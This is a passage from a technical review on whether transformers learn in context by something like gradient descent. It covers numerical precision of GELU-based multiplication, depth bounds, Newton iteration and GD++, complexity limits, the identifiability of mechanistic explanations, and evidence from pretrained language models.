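$$\mathrm{GELU}(u) = \frac u2 + \frac{u^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \dots$$

Since $(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2 = 2xy$, three evaluations give an approximate product:

$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\big[\mathrm{GELU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(y)\big].$$

The formula is accurate only for small $x$ and $y$, so the feed-forward network divides both by a large number $N$ before applying GELU and multiplies the result by $N^2$ afterwards. With exact arithmetic, the error approaches zero as $N$ grows, but rounding prevents this. The next table shows the computed value of $2\cdot 3$, first with exact arithmetic and then with every GELU value rounded to four significant digits, which is slightly more precise than 16-bit floating point.

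| $N$ | Exact arithmetic | Four significant digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5.58 | 5.56 |
| 100 | 5.996 | 6.02 |
| 1,000 | 6.000 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 6.000 | 12.5 |

The three GELU values shrink in proportion to $1/N$, while the difference between them, which contains the product, shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$. If $N$ is too large, rounding wipes out the difference, and multiplying by $N^2$ magnifies the rounding error. The best choice of $N$ depends on the number format and the size of the inputs. With $N=100$, the layer multiplies 2 by 3 accurately, but for 200 times 300 it gives about 620 instead of 60,000.

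Addition has the opposite problem, because the feed-forward layer has to pass a sum through without distorting it. The construction adds a large constant to move the sum to where GELU is almost a straight line, then subtracts the constant afterwards. Rounding can erase a small number in the process. With four significant digits, 10 plus 0.00123 is 10.00, and subtracting 10 leaves 0. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their operations can be as precise as desired "or allowed by system precision".

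Other nonlinear functions make multiplication harder. The function tanh has no squared term, so the construction needs six evaluations per product. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so it can only give a piecewise linear approximation. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u/N) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)/N$, shrinking the inputs does not improve this approximation, and higher accuracy requires more neurons.

### How accurately do trained networks solve least squares?

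Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested trained networks against two standards from numerical analysis. A numerical algorithm should be accurate almost to the limit of the number format, which for 32-bit numbers means a mean squared error of around $10^{-14}$. It should also work on a wide range of problems, whatever distribution they come from.

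In one experiment, researchers trained softmax transformers on noiseless problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than with each step of gradient descent. The gains soon diminished, and networks with 64 layers were hardly better than those with 32. The deepest networks levelled off at a mean squared error near $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent continued to improve and ended up almost a million times more accurate.

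The trained networks' accuracy also depended heavily on the scale of the labels. When Liu and colleagues made the labels ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of about $10^8$. Gradient descent from zero is linear in the labels, so the same change multiplies its squared error after a fixed number of steps by only 100. Approximate multiplication may explain part of the difference, because with the GELU trick, a tenfold increase in one factor can raise the squared error of the product a millionfold.

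#### An expressivity limit

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent into three operations much like *mov*, *aff* and *mul*, and trained transformers on each separately. Two-layer models learned copying and linear maps to a mean squared error of $10^{-8}$. On multiplication, an eight-layer model reached only about $10^{-6}$, or a typical error of 0.001. Wider layers, more heads and larger feed-forward networks helped little.

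They also prove that one single-head softmax attention layer cannot square every input exactly. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the values, so if all inputs become ten times larger, the largest possible output also becomes ten times larger, while the squares become a hundred times larger. The outputs of layer normalisation and of feed-forward layers with GELU or ReLU don't grow faster than their inputs either, so adding more of these layers doesn't remove the limit. A standard transformer can match a gradient step only over a limited range of inputs.

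Besides linear attention, Liu and colleagues studied BaseConv, an architecture that combines convolutions along the sequence with direct, entry-by-entry multiplication of activations. They constructed weights that make BaseConv run gradient descent and tested them in 32-bit arithmetic. The error fell to about $10^{-13}$, and rounding errors did not build up noticeably even with 100 layers. Limited precision therefore does not prevent a network from running gradient descent accurately if its architecture can multiply activations directly.

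#### A learnability limit

BaseConv can express the exact step, which the softmax transformer cannot, but standard end-to-end training did not learn it precisely. On least squares, the error stalled near $10^{-5}$, although far better weights existed in the same architecture.

Liu and colleagues then gave the networks an easier task. Each prompt contained the equations and a current guess, and the network had to output the gradient of the least-squares loss at that guess. A three-layer BaseConv can do this exactly, but training still stalled under both constant and decaying learning rates. It stalled because each training gradient was estimated from a small batch of problems, which made it noisy. Close to the solution, this noise was larger than the part of the gradient that the batches shared, which would have improved the weights.

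To fix this, they measure how closely the gradients from different batches agree, then lower the training learning rate when agreement is high and raise it when agreement is low. They also average the optimizer's updates over time. Three-layer BaseConv and linear attention networks trained this way both computed the gradient with an error of about $10^{-13}$. Ordinary gradient descent using the gradients from these networks reached solutions with an error of about $10^{-12}$.

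This success is narrower than learning gradient descent from examples and queries, because the researchers specified the gradient for the network. They could train networks to perform up to four steps at once with an error of $10^{-10}$, but deeper networks became unstable. Layer normalisation would have stabilised them, but at more than a thousand times less precision.

BaseConv and the linear attention network differed on unfamiliar problems. BaseConv stayed accurate on larger targets, losing 10,000 times less accuracy than the softmax transformer. The linear attention network was almost as fragile as the transformer, and it eventually diverged when its step was repeated. Its architecture could express the exact gradient step, and it matched the gradient nearly perfectly on the training distribution, but training still did not produce a function that was correct everywhere.

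The earlier finding that training reaches the constructed weights also needs qualification. Small errors in those weights hardly affect the loss, so a trained layer can predict well and still be far less precise than a numerical algorithm requires.

### How many layers does convergence take?

If one layer performs one gradient step, depth limits the number of steps. The number needed depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. Gradient descent needs a learning rate small enough to avoid diverging in the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which slows progress in the direction with the smallest. With a learning rate of one over the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the regression weight's error in the slowest direction by $1-1/\kappa$.

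Suppose that $\kappa=100$ and that the error should shrink a thousandfold. The number of steps $k$ must satisfy

$$0.99^k \le 0.001,\qquad k \ge \frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 687 .$$

Gradient descent therefore takes about 690 steps, and the constructed network needs about as many layers. The best constant learning rate would halve this to about 345, still far more than the 64 layers of the deepest transformers that Liu and colleagues trained.

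Precision and depth also interact, because the errors of approximate steps accumulate. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer with $L+1$ layers that approximates $L$ gradient steps for many smooth convex losses, using ReLU in place of the softmax, and proves that its error grows only linearly with $L$. For least squares with the learning rate above, each step also shrinks the errors of earlier steps. If every step adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total is therefore at most $\kappa\delta$, however many steps the transformer takes. With $\kappa=100$, each step may have to be a hundred times more accurate than the final answer.

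#### Preconditioning

Preconditioning can remove most of these steps if the inputs in every prompt have the same covariance $\Lambda$. The network can store $\Lambda^{-1}$ in its weights, as the networks of Ahn and colleagues do. For long prompts, this makes the condition number nearly 1, however large it was before, so a few layers are enough.

A single stored matrix cannot suit every prompt when the covariance varies between prompts. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts whose covariance can have eigenvalues anywhere between 1 and $\kappa$. If the layers only change the labels, as in Proposition 1, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt\kappa$.

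A one-dimensional case shows where the square root comes from. Let $s$ be the average squared input in a prompt, and let layer $\ell$ use the learning rate $a_\ell$. After $L$ layers, the original error has been multiplied by

$$(1-a_1s)(1-a_2s)\cdots(1-a_Ls).$$

This polynomial of degree $L$ equals 1 at $s=0$ and has to be close to zero for every $s$ from 1 to $\kappa$. To drop that quickly and then stay small, a polynomial needs a degree of order $\sqrt\kappa$. The best choice is Chebyshev iteration, which uses a different learning rate in each layer, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove that restricted linear attention can implement it. For $\kappa=100$, the standard bound for this method guarantees a thousandfold reduction after 38 steps instead of 690.

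#### Second-order methods

Even fewer layers are needed if they can change more than the labels, because the degree of the polynomial then triples with every layer instead of rising by one. In this case Gatmiry and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $\log\kappa$. Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix reaches this order. For an invertible matrix $A$, it starts from a rough guess $X_0$ of the inverse and repeats

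$$X_{t+1} = X_t\,(2I - AX_t).$$

Each step squares the remaining error, since $I-AX_{t+1} = (I-AX_t)^2$. In the example with $\kappa=100$, setting $A=S$ and $X_0$ to the identity divided by the largest eigenvalue gives an initial error of 0.99 in the slowest direction. After ten steps the error is $0.99^{1024}$, or about 0.00003. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) constructs each step from two layers of linear attention, so ten steps take 20 layers, plus those that prepare $S$ and use its inverse. Some researchers think that Newton's iteration describes trained transformers better than gradient descent does.

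Saving depth can require much more width. For logistic regression, where the labels are classes instead of numbers, Giannou and colleagues' construction uses very few layers to reach an error $\varepsilon$, but its width grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the error makes the network 256 times wider.

Extra depth can also make a trained network less reliable on prompts unlike those in training. Suppose every training prompt has $s=1$ or $s=4$. Two layers with learning rates 1 and 1/4 then predict perfectly, because $(1-s)(1-s/4)$ is zero at both values. At $s=2.5$ the product is about −0.56, so more than half of the original error remains, with its sign reversed. At $s=9$ the error is ten times the original. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a deep network can have zero training loss and still make large errors on a distribution that differs from the training distribution by an exponentially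 small amount. A looped network avoids this problem if large enough eigenvalues occur in training, because its repeated layer cannot use a separate learning rate for each value of $s$.

### What complexity theory rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, ask which problems a transformer of fixed depth can solve as its input grows. They assume that each number in the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens. For 2,048 tokens, $\log_2 n = 11$, so the 16 or 32 bits used in practice are of this order.

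Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. The circuits for different input lengths must also follow a common pattern. Many researchers believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that if TC⁰ and P differ, these transformers cannot solve all systems of linear equations $Ax=b$ exactly. In their summary, they instead assume that some problems in P need more than logarithmic memory, which would imply that the two classes differ.

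This conclusion may not carry over to least squares. The usual proof that linear systems are among the hardest problems in P concerns systems whose solutions must also be non-negative. Ordinary linear systems can be solved by fast parallel algorithms. The theorem is also about exact answers for arbitrarily large inputs. If the number of unknowns is fixed, least squares reduces to a fixed formula in a few sums over the examples, and the theorem does not rule out computing that formula.

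The restriction to TC⁰ comes more from the fixed depth than from rounding. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the restriction to precision far beyond what is practical. The restriction applies to a single forward pass, so a model that writes out intermediate results and reads them back in, like the one Huang and colleagues studied, falls outside Merrill and Sabharwal's setting.

### When an approximate solution is enough

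A network that predicts from noisy data rarely needs an exact solution. The label noise in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments had a variance of 0.25, so no method could have an expected squared error below 0.25 on a new noisy label. A numerical error of $10^{-8}$ makes no visible difference next to that. Bai and colleagues prove near-optimal predictions for many data distributions, even though most of their constructions are approximate.

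The depth calculation is also too pessimistic for prediction. It measures the error of the regression weights in the slowest direction, where the inputs vary least and errors therefore affect predictions least. If a very long prompt has two independent input coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, the condition number is 100. With equally large regression weights, one step at a learning rate of 1 still removes 99% of the squared prediction error, because nearly all of it comes from the first coordinate. All 690 steps are needed only if the weights themselves must be accurate, or if queries vary much more along the second coordinate than the examples do.

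Some computations need little precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* notes that on the order of $\log n$ bits are enough for an approximation whose error shrinks polynomially with the input length $n$, and the Turing machine construction in *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* works with 2 bits.

For these reasons, limited precision and depth are weak objections to the claim that a transformer learns in context by something like a few gradient steps. They are stronger objections to the claim that it runs gradient descent until convergence. But if a rough solution is good enough, training does little to favor gradient descent over another method that makes nearly the same predictions. Noisy labels weaken that pressure further, since they add to the batch noise that stalled training even on Liu and colleagues' noiseless problems.

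## Does matching gradient descent's outputs mean running gradient descent?

Different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so a match with gradient descent does not show that a network runs it. For a single step from zero, two other descriptions give the same formula. Researchers have more ways to tell the candidates apart in deeper networks. Most of the evidence from those networks counts against plain gradient descent, but it does not establish which algorithm they run instead.

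### Three descriptions of one step

With $W_0=0$, the layer of Proposition 1 predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

In gradient descent terms, this is the weight change $\Delta W$ applied to the query. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, a query of 3 and $\eta=0.1$, the weight change is 0.4 and the prediction is 1.2.

An outer-product associative memory produces the same number without a loss function. It stores each pair by adding the matrix $y_ix_i^\top$ to a running total and recalls a label by multiplying the total by a query. Here the total is $2\cdot1+3\cdot2=8$, and the recalled value is $8\cdot3=24$. Scaling by $\eta/N=0.05$ gives 1.2.

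Kernel smoothing predicts from the labels of similar examples. If the product $x_i^\top x$ measures similarity, the two labels get weights of 3 and 6, and their weighted sum is $2\cdot3+3\cdot6=24$, which again scales to 1.2. The classical form also divides by the sum of the weights, which would give $24/9\approx2.67$, but linear attention doesn't.

These descriptions differ only in where they put the brackets. The memory description adds up the examples before applying the result to the query, while the kernel description compares the query with each example first. All three describe the same multiplications, so their predictions agree on every prompt, and inspecting the layer cannot distinguish them either. Von Oswald and colleagues discuss the kernel description but consider it limited because it comes from looking at only one layer.

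The two methods give different results from the second step. Gradient descent uses the errors left after the first step, 1.6 and 2.2, to raise the weight from 0.4 to 0.7. A memory that stores the original pairs a second time adds another 0.4 and reaches 0.8. The predictions are now 2.1 and 2.4, respectively. After ten steps, gradient descent has a weight of 1.51, close to the least-squares weight of 1.6, whereas the memory has reached 4.0 and keeps growing.

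But one prompt is not enough to rule out the memory, because a single recall with a scale of 0.0875 instead of 0.05 also gives a weight of 0.7. With that scale, the two methods agree on every prompt with the same average squared input, but they can differ on others. For example, if both inputs are 1 and the labels are still 2 and 3, two gradient steps give a weight of 0.475 and the rescaled memory gives 0.4375.

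### GD++

Early in training, the multi-layer linear networks of von Oswald and colleagues aligned well with plain gradient descent, but by the end they aligned much better with the variant GD++. In each layer, GD++ takes a gradient step on the labels and also changes the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs. One attention head can do both. Its value matrix passes on the inputs as well as the errors, and its projection multiplies the input part by $-\gamma$.

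Changing the inputs helps because it evens out the curvature of the regression loss. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ becomes $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ after the transformation. With $\gamma=0.1$, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so one learning rate suits both directions much better. This doesn't help a one-layer network because no later layer would use the transformed inputs, which is why plain gradient descent was enough to describe the one-layer networks.

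GD++ has more adjustable parameters than plain gradient descent. For a network that applies the same layer twice, von Oswald and colleagues fitted one learning rate and one $\gamma$. For a network with five separate layers, they fitted both for each layer, ten parameters in all, and the match was almost perfect. Extra parameters make a match easier to obtain, and the researchers added them after plain gradient descent had failed to match the network.

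Ten numbers are still few for reproducing a ten-component weight vector for each of 10,000 prompts. In the looped networks, one can also read $\gamma$ off the trained weights. For prompts with 25 examples it was 0.099, close to the best value calculated by von Oswald and colleagues. The eigenvalues they report range from 0.097 to 7.7, so this $\gamma$ reduces the largest possible ratio of eigenvalues from about 80 to about 16. Their calculation gives a reason why training should produce this $\gamma$, which a good fit alone would not.

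Tests outside the training range are further evidence against overfitting. The looped networks and GD++ continued to agree when the inputs became larger or came from other distributions. For the five-layer networks, the agreement was weaker far from the training range. Some of that agreement may also be an artefact of clipping. In networks with more than two layers, the researchers clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the transformer and the comparison algorithm. This limits how far the two losses can rise, so both level off. Scaling up the regression weights is also a weak test, because it multiplies the errors of any two methods that are linear in the labels by the same factor, however different the methods are.

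Averaging the trained weights with constructed GD++ weights also left the loss unchanged in the looped networks, but in the five-layer networks it did so only for some random seeds.

### First-order or second-order?

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only gradients. A second-order method also uses curvature, which for least squares is the matrix $S=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ or an approximation of its inverse. Newton's iteration, $X_{t+1}=X_t(2I-SX_t)$, is a second-order method, but its outputs can match gradient descent's. If it starts from $X_0=\eta I$, then $t$ iterations give exactly the regression weight that gradient descent reaches after $2^t$ steps, because each iteration squares the remaining error.

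In the running example $S=2.5$, and one iteration turns 0.1 into $0.1\,(2-2.5\cdot0.1)=0.175$. Multiplying this by 4, the average of $x_iy_i$, gives a weight of 0.7, the same as two gradient steps. A second iteration gives a weight of 1.09, the same as four gradient steps. The outputs of the two methods therefore differ only in how much progress a network makes per layer.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this progress in a standard transformer with 12 softmax layers. They trained it on noiseless problems with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and fitted a new linear read-out to each layer to see how good a prediction they could extract there. For each layer, they looked for the number of gradient steps or Newton iterations whose errors best matched the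 layer's errors.

Between layers 3 and 9, each further layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. Three Newton iterations multiply the equivalent number of gradient steps by eight, so a steady match with Newton's iteration already implies an exponential match with gradient descent. This equivalence is only approximate here, because Fu and colleagues start the iteration from a multiple of $S$. The exponential growth is therefore not additional evidence for Newton's iteration, but it does rule out a network that performs one plain gradient step per layer.

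Overall similarity was less decisive. On a scale where 1 means that two methods' errors are proportional, the transformer scored 0.991 with Newton's iteration and 0.957 with gradient descent. The scores can still distinguish some algorithms. The transformer scored only 0.806 with online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time. An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, came closest to that method, with a score of 0.954.

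Fu and colleagues got a clearer result with badly scaled data. Their inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and they chose new directions for every prompt so that no preconditioner stored in the weights would work. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer still predicted about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for evenly scaled data. With evenly scaled data, the transformer also converged faster than conjugate gradient, which uses gradients much better than plain gradient descent does.

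Fu and colleagues also construct a transformer that performs $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers. Three layers prepare the starting matrix and five read out the prediction. With 12 layers, this construction can perform only four iterations, far short of 21, so the trained network cannot have been running it. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network ran Newton's iteration specifically. The network's layers also matched BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, at a steady rate.

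Giannou and colleagues compared networks of different depths instead of the layers of one network. They trained linear attention models with one to six layers on problems with ten-dimensional inputs and 50 examples. They then varied one coordinate of the query and compared each model's output with the outputs of two algorithms run for as many steps as the model had layers. The algorithms were ordinary Newton iteration, which squares the remaining error at every step, and a third-order version, which cubes it. The trained models fell between the two.

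The third-order version of Newton iteration is too complex for these linear attention networks to reproduce step by step, because it needs higher powers of the matrix to be inverted than their layers can produce. One layer can produce up to the third power and two layers up to the ninth. The third-order method reaches the fifth power after one step and the seventeenth after two, while ordinary Newton iteration reaches only the third and seventh. The figures for the layers are upper limits, which the layers may not reach.

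Both studies find that each layer achieves more than one gradient step, but they differ on how much more. Three Newton iterations per layer would raise the remaining error to the eighth power, whereas the models of Giannou and colleagues raised it to a power between two and three. The studies used different architectures, so the rates need not match. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings about learned algorithms in simplified models carry over to standard transformers.

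GD++ is hard to classify as a first-order or second-order method. If a layer transformed the inputs with $\gamma=1/3$ and then multiplied them by 1.5, it would perform one step of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which drives all singular values of $X$ (its sizes in different directions) towards 1. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in successive layers. Once all of them are 1, a single gradient step solves the regression problem. GD++ omits the multiplication by 1.5, but a larger $\gamma$ and learning rate in later layers can compensate. GD++ can therefore carry out a second-order method if each layer has its own settings, although the trained networks may not have used it this way.

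Fu and colleagues count a later result by Vladymyrov and colleagues in favour of their own account. In that result, a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's iteration and converges as fast. It could equally support von Oswald and colleagues, who had proposed a modified form of gradient descent. The remaining dispute is partly about what to call an algorithm that takes gradient steps on inputs it has already corrected for curvature.

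### The best match changes with network size

Akyürek and colleagues compared trained softmax transformers with textbook methods. They measured the average squared difference between predictions and the difference between regression weights, which they obtained for the transformer by fitting a linear function to its predictions. On noiseless problems with eight-dimensional inputs, their 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of online gradient descent and nearest-neighbour methods matched the network less well.

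With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the prompt exactly, and the network's predictions matched those of the smallest one, which least squares conventionally returns. With noisy labels, the network matched ridge regression, and the best-fitting penalty was always the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the regression weights.

Ridge regression with this penalty is the best possible predictor for such data, so a close match shows that training worked but is weak evidence of how the network computes its answer. The network's errors are more informative. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), an earlier study of noiseless problems with 20-dimensional inputs, a transformer's normalised error was 0.02 after 20 examples, when least squares is already exact, and 0.0006 after 40. Most iterative methods would also be far from converged at 20 examples, because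 random inputs usually give a badly conditioned problem when there are exactly as many examples as dimensions.

Smaller networks leave larger errors to study. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth, one gradient step best matched one-layer networks, ridge regression best matched those with two to four layers, and least squares best matched those with eight or more. They found a similar change when they varied the length of the token vectors. However, these were only the best matches among the candidates they compared, which did not include several gradient steps or Newton's iteration, and one gradient step still fit the one-layer networks poorly.

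The missing candidates matter most for medium-depth networks, because ridge regression and a few gradient steps both shrink the least-squares weight. In the running example, ridge regression with a penalty of 6.43 gives $8/(5+6.43)=0.7$, the same weight as two gradient steps. The two methods give different weights when the curvature differs between directions. If $S$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, two steps at a learning rate of 0.2 recover 96% of the least-squares weight in the steeper direction and 36% in the flatter one. A ridge penalty that also recovers 36% in the flatter direction recovers only 69% in the steeper one.

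Akyürek and colleagues also probed the networks' internal layers, using problems with four-dimensional inputs to train the probes. The probes recovered the sum of labels times inputs, $\sum_i y_ix_i$, from around layer 7 and the least-squares weight from around layer 12. This order is consistent with the network computing the weight from the sum, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's iteration and a direct solution all use that sum. As a control, the researchers probed a network trained with the same regression weight in every prompt, which could make predictions without inferring the weight from the examples. The probes did significantly worse on this network, so the original results were not simply due to the probes computing these quantities themselves.

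A network might also solve least squares without iterating. In the running example, this means dividing to get $8/5=1.6$. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a masked linear attention network that computes the closed-form solution of a simple regression problem. It also reports an example in which a trained network used this method. That network was trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that pushed many weights to zero. This sparsity probably helped training find a construction that someone could write by hand.

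### Which tests separate the candidates?

Changing the inputs distinguishes four methods that agree on the original prompt. With the settings in this table, all four predict 2.1 for the query 3. The last column shows their predictions when the two example inputs and the query are tripled and the labels stay the same. Least squares predicts 4.8 in both cases.

| Method | Original inputs | Inputs tripled |
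|---|---|---|
| Two gradient steps, learning rate 0.1 | 2.1 | −2.7 |
| One Newton iteration from $X_0=0.1$ | 2.1 | −2.7 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 6.43 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Associative memory, scale 0.0875 | 2.1 | 18.9 |

Gradient descent overshoots because the curvature is now nine times as large. A network that runs gradient descent should overshoot too, as the trained one-layer network did. But the first two rows agree on all inputs, so changing the prompt cannot distinguish them.

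Results on shifted inputs can also be evidence against all the candidate algorithms at once. For a fixed set of examples, gradient descent, GD++, Newton's iteration and least squares all make predictions that are linear in the query. When Giannou and colleagues moved a query coordinate beyond the range common in training, their networks' predictions were no longer linear. Liu and colleagues found a similar departure in softmax transformers, which were sensitive to larger labels. In such cases, the algorithm describes the network's behaviour on prompts like those in training, but it isn't the rule the network applies to all prompts.

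Interventions, in which researchers change an intermediate result and observe the effect, can distinguish methods whose outputs always agree. Suppose a two-layer network predicts 2.1 in the running example. If it runs gradient descent as in Proposition 1, the example labels after the first layer are 1.6 and 2.2. A second prompt with the same inputs but labels of 4 and 6 would give intermediate labels of 3.2 and 4.4. Copying these into the first run would raise the second step's contribution to the weight from 0.3 to 0.6, and the prediction from 2.1 to 3.0.

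With Newton's iteration, by contrast, copying the intermediate result would leave the prediction at 2.1. That result is an estimate of $S^{-1}$, which depends only on the inputs and is therefore the same for both prompts. Restoring the original labels 2 and 3 before the second layer would also distinguish gradient descent, which would then predict 2.4, from a memory that never corrects its labels.

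Akyürek, Fu, Giannou and their colleagues draw their evidence from predictions, read-outs and probes rather than from interventions of this kind, so it does not show which intermediate results the later layers use.

### When is a mechanistic explanation unique?

A researcher who intervenes on a network must choose which parts to change, and several choices can pass the same test. Suppose that three attention heads, A, B and C, add 1.2, 1.2 and −1.2 to the prediction. Head A alone reproduces the network's output of 1.2, and so does head B. If an explanation only has to name a circuit (a subset of components) that reproduces the behaviour, both are valid. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found trained networks with multiple circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour.

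A stricter test would require the explanation to predict the effect of removing each head from the full network. Removing head A reduces the output to zero, so an explanation that includes only head B fails, because it implies that removing head A changes nothing. This test excludes many incomplete circuits, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, since two algorithms can use the same heads.

To test whether a network runs an algorithm, a researcher also needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map can be any function, passing the test is weak evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Suppose that the network and the algorithm always give the same answer and that every prompt produces different activations after the first layer. The map can then identify the prompt from the activations and, like a lookup table, return the variable's value even if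 the network never computes it.

The same trick works for interventions. To set the variable to a new value, the map uses the algorithm's output for that value to select activations that make the network produce the same output. As long as such activations exist, the network passes the test. The same network could pass for both two gradient steps and one Newton iteration, even though their intermediate variables differ.

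Requiring the map from activations to variables to be linear makes the claim more meaningful, because each variable must then lie along fixed directions in the activations, which rules out a lookup table. In the constructed gradient-descent network, the corrected labels have their own coordinates, so a linear map can recover them directly. But this requirement assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be wrong. Akyürek and colleagues recovered both of the quantities they probed for more accurately with a small nonlinear network than with a linear probe. A failed linear test could therefore mean that the network does not run the algorithm, or only that it stores the variables in another form.

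A flexible map is easier to trust if it also works on prompts the researcher did not use to fit it, and if it fails on a network whose task does not require the variable. Akyürek and colleagues use a control task to apply the second check to reading a variable from the activations. Intervention tests, which change the variable, would need the same control.

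## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

There is no good evidence that language models trained on ordinary text learn from their prompts by gradient descent. The claim rests partly on a mathematical identity that holds for any weights and partly on similarity scores that untrained networks can match. The evidence against the claim is also limited, because most of it concerns finetuning, where gradient descent changes a model's own weights, while the constructions in the proofs solve a small regression problem inside the prompt. The most detailed study of few-shot prompts (prompts with a few solved examples) found that the models look up labels by class.

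### Identities that hold for all weights

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that in-context learning is implicit finetuning. They start from a linear layer with initial weight $W_0$ that gradient descent has trained on inputs $x_i$. For a new input $x$, the layer computes

$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x),$$

where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$, multiplied by minus the learning rate. The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the error signals as values and the inputs as keys.

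They then read the equation in the other direction. After dropping the softmax from an attention head, they split its output into a part from the query text and a part from the examples:

$$\Big(W_{\text{query}}+\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)q .$$

"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" interprets the sum as a weight update and the values $v_i$ as "meta-gradients". But the algebra does not require the values to be errors. In gradient descent, the error $e_i$ is zero when the layer already predicts example $i$ correctly. The value $v_i$ is the token's representation multiplied by the value matrix, so it need not be zero in that case.

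Suppose a head with arbitrary weights receives the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, and its key is the input $x$ and its value is $0.5x-0.3y$. The values are −0.1 and 0.1, so the "update" is $-0.1\cdot1+0.1\cdot2=0.1$. This can even be described as a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 on the loss $L(W)=-W$, but that loss has no minimum and does not measure how well $W$ fits the examples. The identity holds both before and after training, so we cannot use it to determine what training produced.

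Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general identity that keeps the softmax. They consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone, and $a+\delta$ the output when the prompt also contains the examples. Removing the examples and changing $W$ by

$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

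leaves the network's output unchanged, because $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$. For example, if $W=(2,1)$, $a=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(0,2)$, then $\Delta W=(2,0)$ and both sides equal 4. For another query with $a=(0,1)$ and the same $\delta$, the update is $(0,2)$. A gradient step on the examples would give the same update for every query.

Dherin and colleagues note that this result, too, holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also write the updates, one for each additional token, as steps of gradient descent, but remark that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way with suitable linear losses. The identity still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. In their experiments, the implicit updates converged with attention as the prompt grew but not with the recurrent network, so satisfying the identity does not guarantee useful learning.

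Some of Dherin and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they could have failed. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in nearly the same direction as updates from finetuning on the same examples. In a one-layer network, a single update fitted to 100 queries also worked approximately for new ones. However, neither network was a language model. Dherin and colleagues also give another existence proof, showing that for specially chosen linear attention weights, the implicit update equals one gradient step on least squares.

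### Similarity to finetuning

Dai and colleagues supported their claim with experiments on six text classification datasets, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They supplied up to 32 examples, either in the prompt or as training data for a single pass of SGD that changed only the key and value matrices. With the examples in the prompt, the smaller model correctly answered 86% of the test questions that it got right after finetuning but not before, and the larger model answered 89%.

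This overlap is weak evidence, because in-context learning was much more accurate than finetuning on most of the datasets. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the smaller model was right 93% of the time with examples in the prompt and 74% of the time after finetuning. With accuracy that high, in-context learning would have shared most of finetuning's correct answers whatever its mechanism.

A second measure compared how the two methods changed each attention layer's output. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.19 in the smaller model and about 0.22 in the larger, versus roughly zero for random changes. Dai and colleagues also modified attention by analogy with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, and average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the modification adds a running average of earlier values that favours recent text, which they note is already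 known to help language models. The improvement may therefore be unrelated to gradient descent.

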